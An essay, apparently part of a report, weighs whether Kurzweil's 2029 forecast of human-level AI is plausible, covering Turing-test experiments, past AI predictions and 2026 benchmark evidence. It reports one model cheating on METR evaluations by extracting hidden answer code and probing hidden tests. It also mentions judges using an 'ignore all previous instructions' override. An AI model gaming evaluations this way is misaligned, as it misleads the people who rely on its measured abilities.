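If the judges had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have chosen it as the human about half the time. They chose it in 73% of games, so they must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, go further and treat any score over 50% as a sign that something is wrong with the experiment. They point out that about a quarter of the judges failed to spot even ELIZA, that nobody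 earned a bonus for a correct answer, and that playing both roles may have confused people.

These are good reasons to suspect that some judges weren't trying very hard. But lack of effort doesn't fully explain the result, because the same judges did much better against ELIZA than against GPT-4.5 with its persona.

Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result in New Zealand. They tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in 37 games with no time limit. The judge sat alone in a room with two laptops, one for each candidate, and each participant played only once. Students and staff of computer science and philosophy could not take part, because Turing said that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. The judges took about 14 minutes on average, and 36 of the 37 identified the computer correctly.

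The team also played Turing's original game 37 times, with a man imitating a woman. The men fooled 21 of the 37 judges, so the judges did no better than guessing. By Turing's standard, the machine had to fool about as many judges as the men did, but it fooled one.

The most recent experiment took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from formal Finnish. Thirty-six judges took part by text over the internet, with no time limit, and played for between 30 and 100 minutes. Each questioned a person and the model and saw both answers side by side. Seventeen judged correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so as a group they did no better than chance.

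| Experiment | Model | Time | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 without a persona | 5 minutes | 64% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B with a persona | 5 minutes | 71% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo with a persona | No limit, about 14 minutes on average | 97% |
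| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 with a persona | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 47% |

In the Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen had decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. With only 36 judges, about two thirds would have had to be right for the difference to count as significant. A small experiment makes it easier for a machine to pass, because a moderate ability to detect it can go unnoticed. The even split is still impressive for a model not designed for this game, but a larger group of judges might do somewhat better than chance.

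### Why the results differ

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes. The best check on this is the fifteen-minute experiment that Jones and Bergen ran later, with 205 online workers and almost three times as many messages per game. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5, so either the model or the extra time could explain the change in the top score. But Llama 3.1 took part in both experiments, and online workers chose it as the human in 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the fifteen-minute ones. Extra time seems to have helped the judges a little, though different people took part and the judges were still wrong more often than right.

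The New Zealand data support this explanation less than one might expect. The length of a game had no significant effect on whether the judge was right. Only four of the 74 games of both kinds lasted five minutes or less, and the judges were right in all four. But the judges made only one mistake against the computer, so there was very little error for the length of a game to explain.

The length of a game can also be misleading. The Finnish games were much longer than the others, but the judges asked only about five questions each on average. They also had to answer someone else's questions and record a verdict, a confidence level and a reason after every exchange. A judge who asks five questions in an hour probably learns less than one who asks twenty in fifteen minutes and follows up on strange answers.

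Prompting, the written instructions given to the model, made a larger difference. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Rahimov and colleagues found a similar effect with a very small model in a five-minute paired test, in which 93% of the judges correctly identified the model when it had no persona and 71% when it had one. The models were mostly instructed to hide their abilities. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona for the Finnish test, which included giving short answers, forgetting details and avoiding balanced arguments. The New Zealand team instead asked for formal language in answers of up to two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes, and this odd mixture may have revealed that GPT-4-Turbo was a machine.

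The rules allow this kind of acting, since Turing's game is about deception and the 2002 bet permits invented histories. But Kurzweil's objection to Eugene Goostman applies here too. A shy young person who writes in slang and doesn't know much gives the judge less to examine than an articulate adult would. The persona is easier to keep up for five minutes than for two hours, which gives the judge time to ask what this person reads, believes and remembers.

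How well the judges know current AI matters just as much. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, most judges made small talk, and they gave writing style as a reason for their verdicts far more often than knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for manipulating chatbots, such as telling the candidate to ignore all previous instructions. Students identified the machines more often than the online workers did, and asked more questions about logic and mathematics.

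Many of the Finnish judges held the outdated belief that a language model could not write colloquial Finnish, so they took colloquial answers as a sign of a person. In 23 exchanges where they gave this reason, they were right twice and wrong 15 times. Questions about what a model can and can't do worked better. So did questions about memories, feelings and tastes, though only slightly.

A machine's score can therefore go up or down without any change in the machine. If Finns learn that chatbots write good slang, the same model will be less likely to fool them. Modern models can also fail because they have too much knowledge. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges correctly identified the human because the person lacked some knowledge that any AI would have. A machine that fails for this reason differs from people, but the failure doesn't show that it is less intelligent.

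Rahimov and colleagues tried to improve several conditions at once. In their simpler test, people had two minutes with a single candidate, which was always a machine, and 44% recognised it as one. In the harder test, they had five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and earned double pay for a correct answer. Accuracy rose to 71%. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, but a serious test would include all of them, and the rules of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet give judges much more time.

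### The bet in late 2026

None of these experiments followed the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, which give the judge two hours with each candidate. Even in the fifteen-minute games, the judge had to divide the time between two candidates. The choice of judges may matter even more. Kapor or his nominee will help to appoint them, and has good reason to ask for people who know how language models work and will go beyond small talk.

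Kurzweil, his nominee, another committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call for a session at any time, but a committee member who wants to hold one before 2029 has to find the money. The Foundation does not have to conduct more than two sessions before the final one, scheduled for 2029. Kurzweil can therefore wait for better models.

Forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and on 30 October 2025 the forecast from 525 participants was 85%. That figure is almost a year old and predates the Finnish experiment. On the same date, forecasters on a separate question gave 10 May 2029 as their middle estimate for when an AI would first pass a long test with well-informed judges who were trying to expose it. That is less than eight months before Kurzweil's deadline.

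## Do futurists predict worse than AI researchers?

Nobody has shown that futurists are worse than AI researchers at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Several founders of the field made predictions that were off by decades, and the best-known study comparing experts with non-experts misclassified them. Luu's comparison of futurists with industry insiders was not about human-level AI, so it doesn't settle the question.

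### The researchers' own failed dates

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s. In a 1957 lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they said that machines able to think, learn and create already existed. They added that, in "a visible future", such machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In the published version, they also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, about thirty years later than they had predicted.

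In *The shape of automation for men and management*, Simon (1965) predicted that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years. AGIRecord, a website that tracks such forecasts, marks this one as wrong in its entry *simon-1965* because no machine in 1985 came close. *This week in The History of AI* credits the sentence to another of Simon's books, *The New Science of Management Decision*, which came out in 1960. In that case, the forecast would have failed five years earlier.

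I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker, was more careful than Simon. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he called it "more probable than not" that by the end of the century someone would build a machine far more intelligent than any person. A forecaster who claims only slightly better than even odds should expect to be wrong almost half the time, so Good's failed prediction counts against him less than Simon's does.

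Marvin Minsky wrote in his 1967 book *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The book is better evidence of what he thought, because the quotation comes from an excited article by the journalist Brad Darrach about a robot called Shakey.

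Hans Moravec used the same kind of calculation as Kurzweil. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated the brain's computing power at about ten trillion calculations per second and expected a supercomputer to match it by about 2010. The fastest supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, earlier than he expected, but nobody had a humanlike machine in 2010.

The futurist Ian Pearson made a similar mistake in 2015. In an interview to promote a Terminator film, published by Trusted Reviews as *Robots could dominate humanity by 2025, says futurist*, he said that a conscious computer, smarter than a human, could exist within ten years. By the end of 2025 AI systems beat most people on many tests, but nobody had shown that one was conscious. Pearson said only that it "could happen", the same hedge that makes Warwick's dates hard to mark wrong. Like Warwick, he hoped that people would upgrade their brains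 in time, so he wanted developers to postpone strong AI until 2040 or 2045. The article credits him with over 85% accuracy for predictions ten years ahead but doesn't identify who scored them.

| Forecaster | Made in | Years ahead | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | 10 | A computer is world chess champion |
| Simon | 1965 | 20 | Machines can do any work a person can |
| Good | 1965 | 35 | An ultraintelligent machine probably exists |
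| Minsky, in his book | 1967 | About 30 | The problem of creating AI is substantially solved |
| Minsky, as Life quoted him | 1970 | 3 to 8 | A machine has average human intelligence |
| Moravec | 1988 | 22 | A supercomputer has the brain's computing power |
| Pearson | 2015 | 10 | A conscious machine smarter than people could exist |

These forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so they are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Researchers who volunteer a date in print may also be unusually optimistic. Armstrong and colleagues think a survey published in 1973 by the AI researcher Donald Michie points to some such difference from the rest of the field, though they stress that it is a single piece of evidence.

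### Ninety-five predictions

A fairer comparison needs a collection that includes forgotten forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) used one assembled by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI.

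The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year:

- For a range of dates, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the prediction combined several experts' opinions, he took the middle expert's date.
- If the forecaster dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

The predicted dates were widely scattered, and two predictions were often fifty years apart, but many dates fell 16 to 25 years after the forecaster made the prediction. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions (34%) that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, and 13 of the 33 (39%) that they counted as non-expert. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 75 years after each prediction, about 13% would have fallen in that range.

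One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away is convenient because it is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during that researcher's career. This explanation may be unfair to people who sincerely expected the project to take about twenty years. Of the forecasts in the table above, only Simon's of 1965 and Moravec's gave dates about twenty years away.

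Whether Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 falls in the cluster depends on when he stated it. The date was 30 years away in 1999, which is outside the cluster, but 24 years away in 2005 and 17 in 2012, which are both inside it. He is also a clear exception to the rule that AI is always twenty years away, because 2029 is now three years off and he hasn't moved the date.

The finding that drew the most attention was that supposed experts and non-experts gave similar forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on the date of AI. They also found that both groups' predictions resembled the 15 whose dates had already passed without AI arriving. This last comparison is less damning than it sounds, because a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 could not have failed by 2012, however bad it was. The 15 failures therefore had to be either old or very short-range.

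### The misread column

Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the study had not compared experts with non-experts. The study's public spreadsheet had no column for expertise, but it had one for the method behind each prediction, with eight possible entries, such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts, and Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have misread the column.

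The "expert" label seems to have covered both experts who trusted their own intuition without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who interviewed researchers could count as an expert. Darrach, who wrote the Life article, was classed as an expert, but Warwick, a professor who built robots, was not. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups because the spreadsheet contained several predictions by each.

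Grace thought only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, though about thirty more were doubtful for other reasons. The two groups therefore differed somewhat in expertise, but the sorting was too poor to support the claim that expertise makes no difference.

Armstrong then divided the same predictions into four new groups, and Grace published his results. "AGI researchers" here means people who work on general intelligence rather than narrower problems such as vision or translation.

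| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The futurists' predictions are much closer to those of AGI researchers than AGI researchers' predictions are to those of other AI researchers. This may be partly because people who think general intelligence is near have more reason to spend a career on it or write a popular book about it.

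Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. The percentages for AGI researchers are consistent with a group of only 13 predictions, in which each prediction would account for nearly 8 percentage points. The seven-point gap between AGI researchers and futurists could therefore easily be due to chance. The gap between AGI researchers and the "others" is much harder to attribute to chance.

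The correction doesn't affect the scatter of dates, which never depended on who was an expert. Armstrong also still saw a tendency, though a milder one, to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the "others". It is strong only among AGI researchers and futurists.

These figures show how far ahead people placed their dates, not how accurate they were. In 2012, every date was either already wrong or still in the future. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, many futurists and AGI researchers will have predicted better than the cautious majority of AI researchers. If it arrives in 2100, the reverse will be true.

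Writing for RAND in 2026, Sarma and colleagues repeat the original claim that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions", although a correction had been public for ten years. They disclose that language models drafted most of their text and that human researchers checked the facts, so both apparently missed the correction.

Kurzweil and Warwick are hard to classify as either futurists or AI researchers, even in an accurate dataset. Armstrong and colleagues later classed Kurzweil as an AI expert because of his engineering work, and Warwick had a similar claim, but both men were also futurists.

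### Do people expect AI just in time to save them?

According to the *Maes–Garreau law*, people predict that a great technological change will happen just within their own lifetime. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed the law in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had influenced him. The usual explanation is wishful thinking, because a sufficiently advanced AI might save the forecaster from dying.

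Kurzweil was born in 1948 and will be 81 in 2029, the year he predicts for human-level AI. When he first published that date, an American man of his age could expect to live to his late seventies, so the prediction falls very close to the end of an average life. His date for the singularity, 2045, fits this pattern less well because he will be 97. Warwick, born in 1954, will be 96 in 2050, also well past the age a British man could expect to reach when Warwick wrote his book.

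The law therefore fits only one of these three dates, and only roughly. Wishful thinking makes little sense as an explanation for Warwick's date, since in his story the machines put people in labour camps. Kurzweil's date for life extension is more revealing, because his living to see 2045 depends on it. He has moved it from about 2011, when he turned 63, to 2032, when he will be 84. This has kept it within reach as he has aged, while he has not changed his 2029 date.

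Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is only slightly more than the 17% or so expected if the dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around that point. The misread column doesn't affect this result, because the test uses only ages and dates.

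If the law held, younger forecasters would also place AI further away than older ones. A 30-year-old would predict it in about fifty years, and a 70-year-old in about fifteen. A 50-year-old who says "in thirty years" will fit the law by accident, so a few well-known middle-aged examples can't establish it.

### Why nobody is good at this

Psychologists who study expert judgement have found that accuracy depends more on the task than on the person. Experts do well when they repeat a task often, learn quickly whether they were right, can break the problem into parts and have some objective way to analyse it. Weather forecasters have most of these advantages. Armstrong and Sotala checked predictions of when AI will arrive against a list of such conditions. The only clearly favourable one they found was that people expect these forecasts to contain errors.

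The lack of feedback does the most harm to these predictions. A researcher who predicts human-level AI for 2045 may die before anyone can check the prediction. Smaller predictions along the way can supply some feedback, but Kurzweil graded his own too generously to learn much from them. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that readers should trust Kurzweil's model of computing more than his judgement.

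Forecasters also predicted different things. When Armstrong reduced the 95 predictions to single years, he had to mix dates for partial AI with dates for machines far beyond people. He justified this by noting that the two kinds were about equally common, which keeps the average roughly right but increases the scatter. Some forecasters whose dates are fifty years apart may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

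Forecasters also have no earlier human-level AI to learn from, whereas a builder can estimate how long a bridge will take by looking at other bridges. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between *grind*, progress that comes from applying more work and money, and *insight*, progress that needs an unexpected idea. People can forecast grind tolerably well. Video games often come out late, for example, but the announced dates are rarely absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Insight is harder to forecast, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture.

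Kurzweil's forecast of computing power is about progress that comes from steady work rather than new insights. He disagreed with McDermott and Allen about whether software advances the same way, and forecasters who argue from Moore's law to AI often skip that question.

Because of these difficulties, AI researchers have less of an advantage than one might expect. Sarma and colleagues point out that researchers know about AI but have little practice at forecasting, while the best general forecasters have the practice but know less about AI. Nobody has evidence on how to weigh one kind of expertise against the other. Surveys of researchers are still useful because they record what a whole field thinks, but the same problem applies to them.

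### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and the chess ratings

Experts can sometimes predict better by building a model than by giving their opinion. They write down which facts matter and how much, combine them in a simple formula, and accept its answer even when it feels wrong. Studies in other fields have found that such formulas often beat the experts who designed them. A formula treats every case the same way, and other people can check its assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues think the history of AI supports the same conclusion, and two of their five case studies show why reputation is a poor substitute for a model.

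The earlier case is the proposal that gave the field its name. In 1955 John McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College studying artificial intelligence. They hoped to learn how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these that summer.

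A careful reader in 1955 would have had good reason to trust the Dartmouth organisers. Shannon had founded information theory, and Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer. Their proposal divided the problem into sensible parts and recognised many of the difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues suspect that the organisers were confident because they had often reduced complicated problems to simple models, and the problems in the proposal looked similar. Computers could already do mathematics that only highly trained people could manage, so there was no obvious reason to think understanding a sentence would be harder.

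It was much harder. Researchers later named this surprise *Moravec's paradox*. Computers can easily do many things that people find hard, but they do poorly at seeing, walking and other things that people do without thinking. The small memory of Rochester's computer, the IBM 701, might have worried the organisers. It held 73,728 bits, or about nine kilobytes. To expect intelligence from such a machine, they had to assume that nearly all the processing in a human brain was unnecessary.

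The other case is Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI. He published a combative paper, *Alchemy and AI*, at RAND in 1965, the year of Simon's twenty-year forecast. Dreyfus had noticed that early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties, then disappointment, and he expected this pattern to continue. His reasons were that ordinary language is ambiguous, that people rely on context to interpret it, and that they recognise objects through unconscious processes that the programs of the time lacked.

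Dreyfus was right about the next few decades, largely for the reasons he gave, but a reader in 1965 would have had little reason to believe an outsider who insulted the experts. He also went beyond his evidence when he suggested that computers might be close to their limits and that people could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought they would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. Today's chatbots run on digital computers and cope well with ambiguous sentences.

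Dreyfus had no formula, so his success only loosely supports the use of models. His forecast held up where it relied on a pattern anyone could check, but he misjudged where the limit lay, which he had estimated by feel. The Dartmouth organisers had better credentials but relied on a feeling that the problems they faced were like the ones they had already solved. Five famous cases can't prove a general rule, particularly when the people proposing the rule chose them.

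Chess is a cleaner example. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in the first edition of their AI textbook. They extended the line and predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997, and it did. Simon and Newell, two of the most accomplished researchers in the field, had made a prediction in 1957 that was wrong by thirty years. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because Russell and Norvig published in 1995 and were predicting only two years ahead, while in 1957 there was hardly any trend to extend.

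Gruetzemacher and colleagues could find no scale for general intelligence equivalent to chess ratings. Forecasters can extrapolate a related trend, as Moravec and Kurzweil did with computing power, but they then have to guess how much computing power a mind requires and how long the software will take to develop. Moravec's extrapolation was accurate enough, but there was still no thinking machine in 2010.

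## Is human-level AI by 2029 plausible on the evidence of late 2026?

Human-level AI by the end of 2029 is plausible if it means a system that can do most intellectual work at a computer as well as a good professional. It is much less likely if the system must also do physical work or equal the best expert in every field. AI has improved very quickly on tests, but it is less dependable in ordinary work than its scores suggest. In surveys, researchers still give dates around 2050.

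### What has to exist by 2029?

Kurzweil has described his target in several ways. On the radio programme Science Friday, he said he had predicted AGI for 2029, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do". On a 2024 podcast, he said that by 2029 AI "will match any person", according to The Independent's *Google’s AI prophet fast tracks singularity prediction*. TWiT, a technology podcast network, quotes a stricter definition, under which AGI can do "what an expert in every field can do" in all fields at once.

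If "any person" means an ordinary adult, Kurzweil's prediction requires only modest further progress, because chatbots already answer most written questions better than an ordinary adult would. The strictest standard is to match the leading experts in every field, which no human has met, since nobody is both a leading surgeon and a leading tax lawyer. "Anything a human can do" also includes fixing a boiler, which requires a robot as well as a program.

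Kurzweil seems to expect something close to the strict standard. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he argues that a machine will have to hide some of its abilities to pass the Turing test, because a candidate who solves any mathematical problem instantly can't be human. He thinks that by the time a machine passes, it will be far better than the best people in most fields. If he is right, the date depends on whatever machines learn last, and their successes in other subjects are little help in predicting it.

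In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use a definition between these extremes. They plan for a system that equals the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive but find 2030 plausible. This is a weaker claim than Kurzweil's, because a safety team has good reason to prepare for an early date even if it thinks a later one is more likely.

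### How long a task can AI finish?

Forecasters cite METR's *time horizon* more than any other measure. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system may take only minutes.

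METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. The January figures implied that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months.

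METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Mythos figure is therefore a lower bound, and a much better model might get nearly the same result.

METR (2026) had another problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

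The table shows why the growth rate matters so much. It assumes a horizon of exactly 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos, and a working year of 2,000 hours. The end of 2029 is 45 months after that evaluation.

| Doubling time | Doublings by the end of 2029 | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 11.25 | About 19 years of work |
| 7 months, METR's estimate for 2019–2025 | 6.4 | About 8 months of work |
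| 12 months | 3.75 | About 5 weeks of work |

If the first row is right, an AI system could attempt half a career's work as a single project, which would satisfy most definitions of human-level AI for software. If the last row is right, it would be a very useful assistant that still needed someone to divide up a large project and check the parts. Nobody can tell from the present data which row is right, especially since the measurements become unreliable where they would be most informative.

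### Puzzles and mathematics

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that tests how efficiently a system learns something new. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its *harness*, the software that connects a model to a task and manages what it can see and remember. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the lower score came from the Foundation's neutral harness, and the higher one from a specialised harness that OpenAI's rivals can't use.

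The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing companies. It is less clear which figure suits Kurzweil's forecast, because a thinking machine can include any software its makers like. But a system that needs a harness adapted to each new kind of problem is less general than a person, who usually doesn't need one.

Astra was also efficient, beating the human standard on 96% of the levels and using about half as many actions as people did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people may look back on Astra as the first AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't accept the test as proof of AGI, because its puzzles are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same result. Jobs such as sales and nursing are more open and less predictable.

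Progress in mathematics is just as striking. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems written by mathematicians, was about 5% in July 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI later corrected the problems, and Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the problems changed, but the corrections can't account for a rise of more than 90 points.

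Astra is stronger in some fields than in others. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 overall on Epoch's index, which combines results from many tests, and a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scores 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These differences are small, though, and both fields have problems with checkable answers. The index is a much weaker guide to performance in jobs where people disagree about what a good result would be.

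### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI systems that do AI research would be a direct example of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and would make forecasts based on past progress too cautious.

In September, METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten working days of access and used five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly. It received no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

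METR has since investigated Anthropic with much deeper access. Its main conclusion, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with less and less human help.

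If that pace holds steady, the three years to the end of 2029 will bring as much progress as six years at the old rate, or roughly four to nine years' worth across METR's range. Progress could also keep accelerating, and METR found no bottleneck that would prevent it.

This is probably the best recent evidence for Kurzweil's date, but outsiders can't check all of it. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part that matters most for predicting what happens next. The case for steady acceleration also relies on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump, with Mythos.

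A smaller study suggests that AI can run experiments but can't yet match human researchers at judging whether they amount to good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and Anthropic has since released better models. Still, the results suggest that AI could speed up research a great deal while people continue to decide what to study and which results to believe.

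Sarma and colleagues proposed two signs that would count against longer timelines: an AI system independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI largely automating more than half of AI research. A doubling in the pace of progress doesn't establish either, but both now look possible well before 2029.

### Why do test scores overstate what AI does at work?

A worker who fails half the time is not much use, and horizons shrink quickly when the required success rate rises. Suppose the odds of success are inversely proportional to the length of the task:

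p / (1 − p) = h / t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the horizon at 50%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of h. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is a ninety-ninth of h. If h is 16 hours, the horizon is four hours at 80% and less than ten minutes at 99%. Real systems won't follow this formula exactly, but it shows how a machine can complete some two-day projects and still need supervision on short ones.

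In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the problem goes beyond the success rate. METR and similar groups mostly need tasks that a program can score, and these tend to have clearer instructions and more definite answers than ordinary work. Naam compares the forecasts with OpenAI's published data on its own staff's use of AI. In that data, the length of real research tasks that AI could do with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. It also fell behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years.

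Mowshowitz, however, thinks that AI research is several months *ahead* of the same scenario. Both could be right, because they are measuring different things at different companies. Naam looks at how long a task OpenAI's models can handle, and he has little data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures. METR investigated how fast models are improving at Anthropic. A company could improve its models twice as fast without any of them becoming reliable on long, untidy projects. Naam's evidence also covers only about four months, a short time for judging a trend.

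OpenAI's newest model shows how uneven the progress is. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some fields. But most of the users Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* were unhappy with it. He found that it could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company has more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". User comments on a blog are weaker evidence than a controlled study, but an assistant that misunderstands its instructions hasn't yet matched "any person", however good it is at mathematics.

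### Robots and the limits of language models

Physical work is the weakest part of the case for 2029 on Kurzweil's broadest definition. In a talk in 2000, transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec expected robot vacuum cleaners before 2010 and, perhaps by that year, robots with arms that could do many different chores by running different programs. Only the vacuum cleaners arrived. He thought the general-purpose robots would need about ten more years before they could learn from experience as a mouse does, and two more generations before they could reason.

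Recent advances in AI have helped robots recognise objects and follow spoken instructions. But developers can't download trillions of examples of how to grip a pan, as they can with text, and a robot that makes a mistake may break something. Three years is a short time to develop a robot that can do whatever a person can. Someone who counts only intellectual work, as Shah and colleagues do, can ignore this problem.

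Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that language models will reach human level even in intellectual work. He calls them "not a viable path" to it, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He thinks machines need to learn how the physical world behaves, which text describes only indirectly. If he is right, researchers still have to develop a different kind of system, and 2029 is probably too early. The results in mathematics make it harder to believe that language models are close to their limits, but they don't refute him, since a proof requires no knowledge of how physical objects behave.

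The psychologist Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic, disputed in September that Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. His view is easy to accept, given how Astra's successor treats its users, but it concerns AI in 2026 and does not settle whether AI could reach human level by 2029.

### What forecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It also surveyed *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good forecasting record on other questions. The other forecasts below come from Metaculus and from the AI Impacts survey of researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite.

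| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What has to exist | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
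| Metaculus, about 1,800 users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
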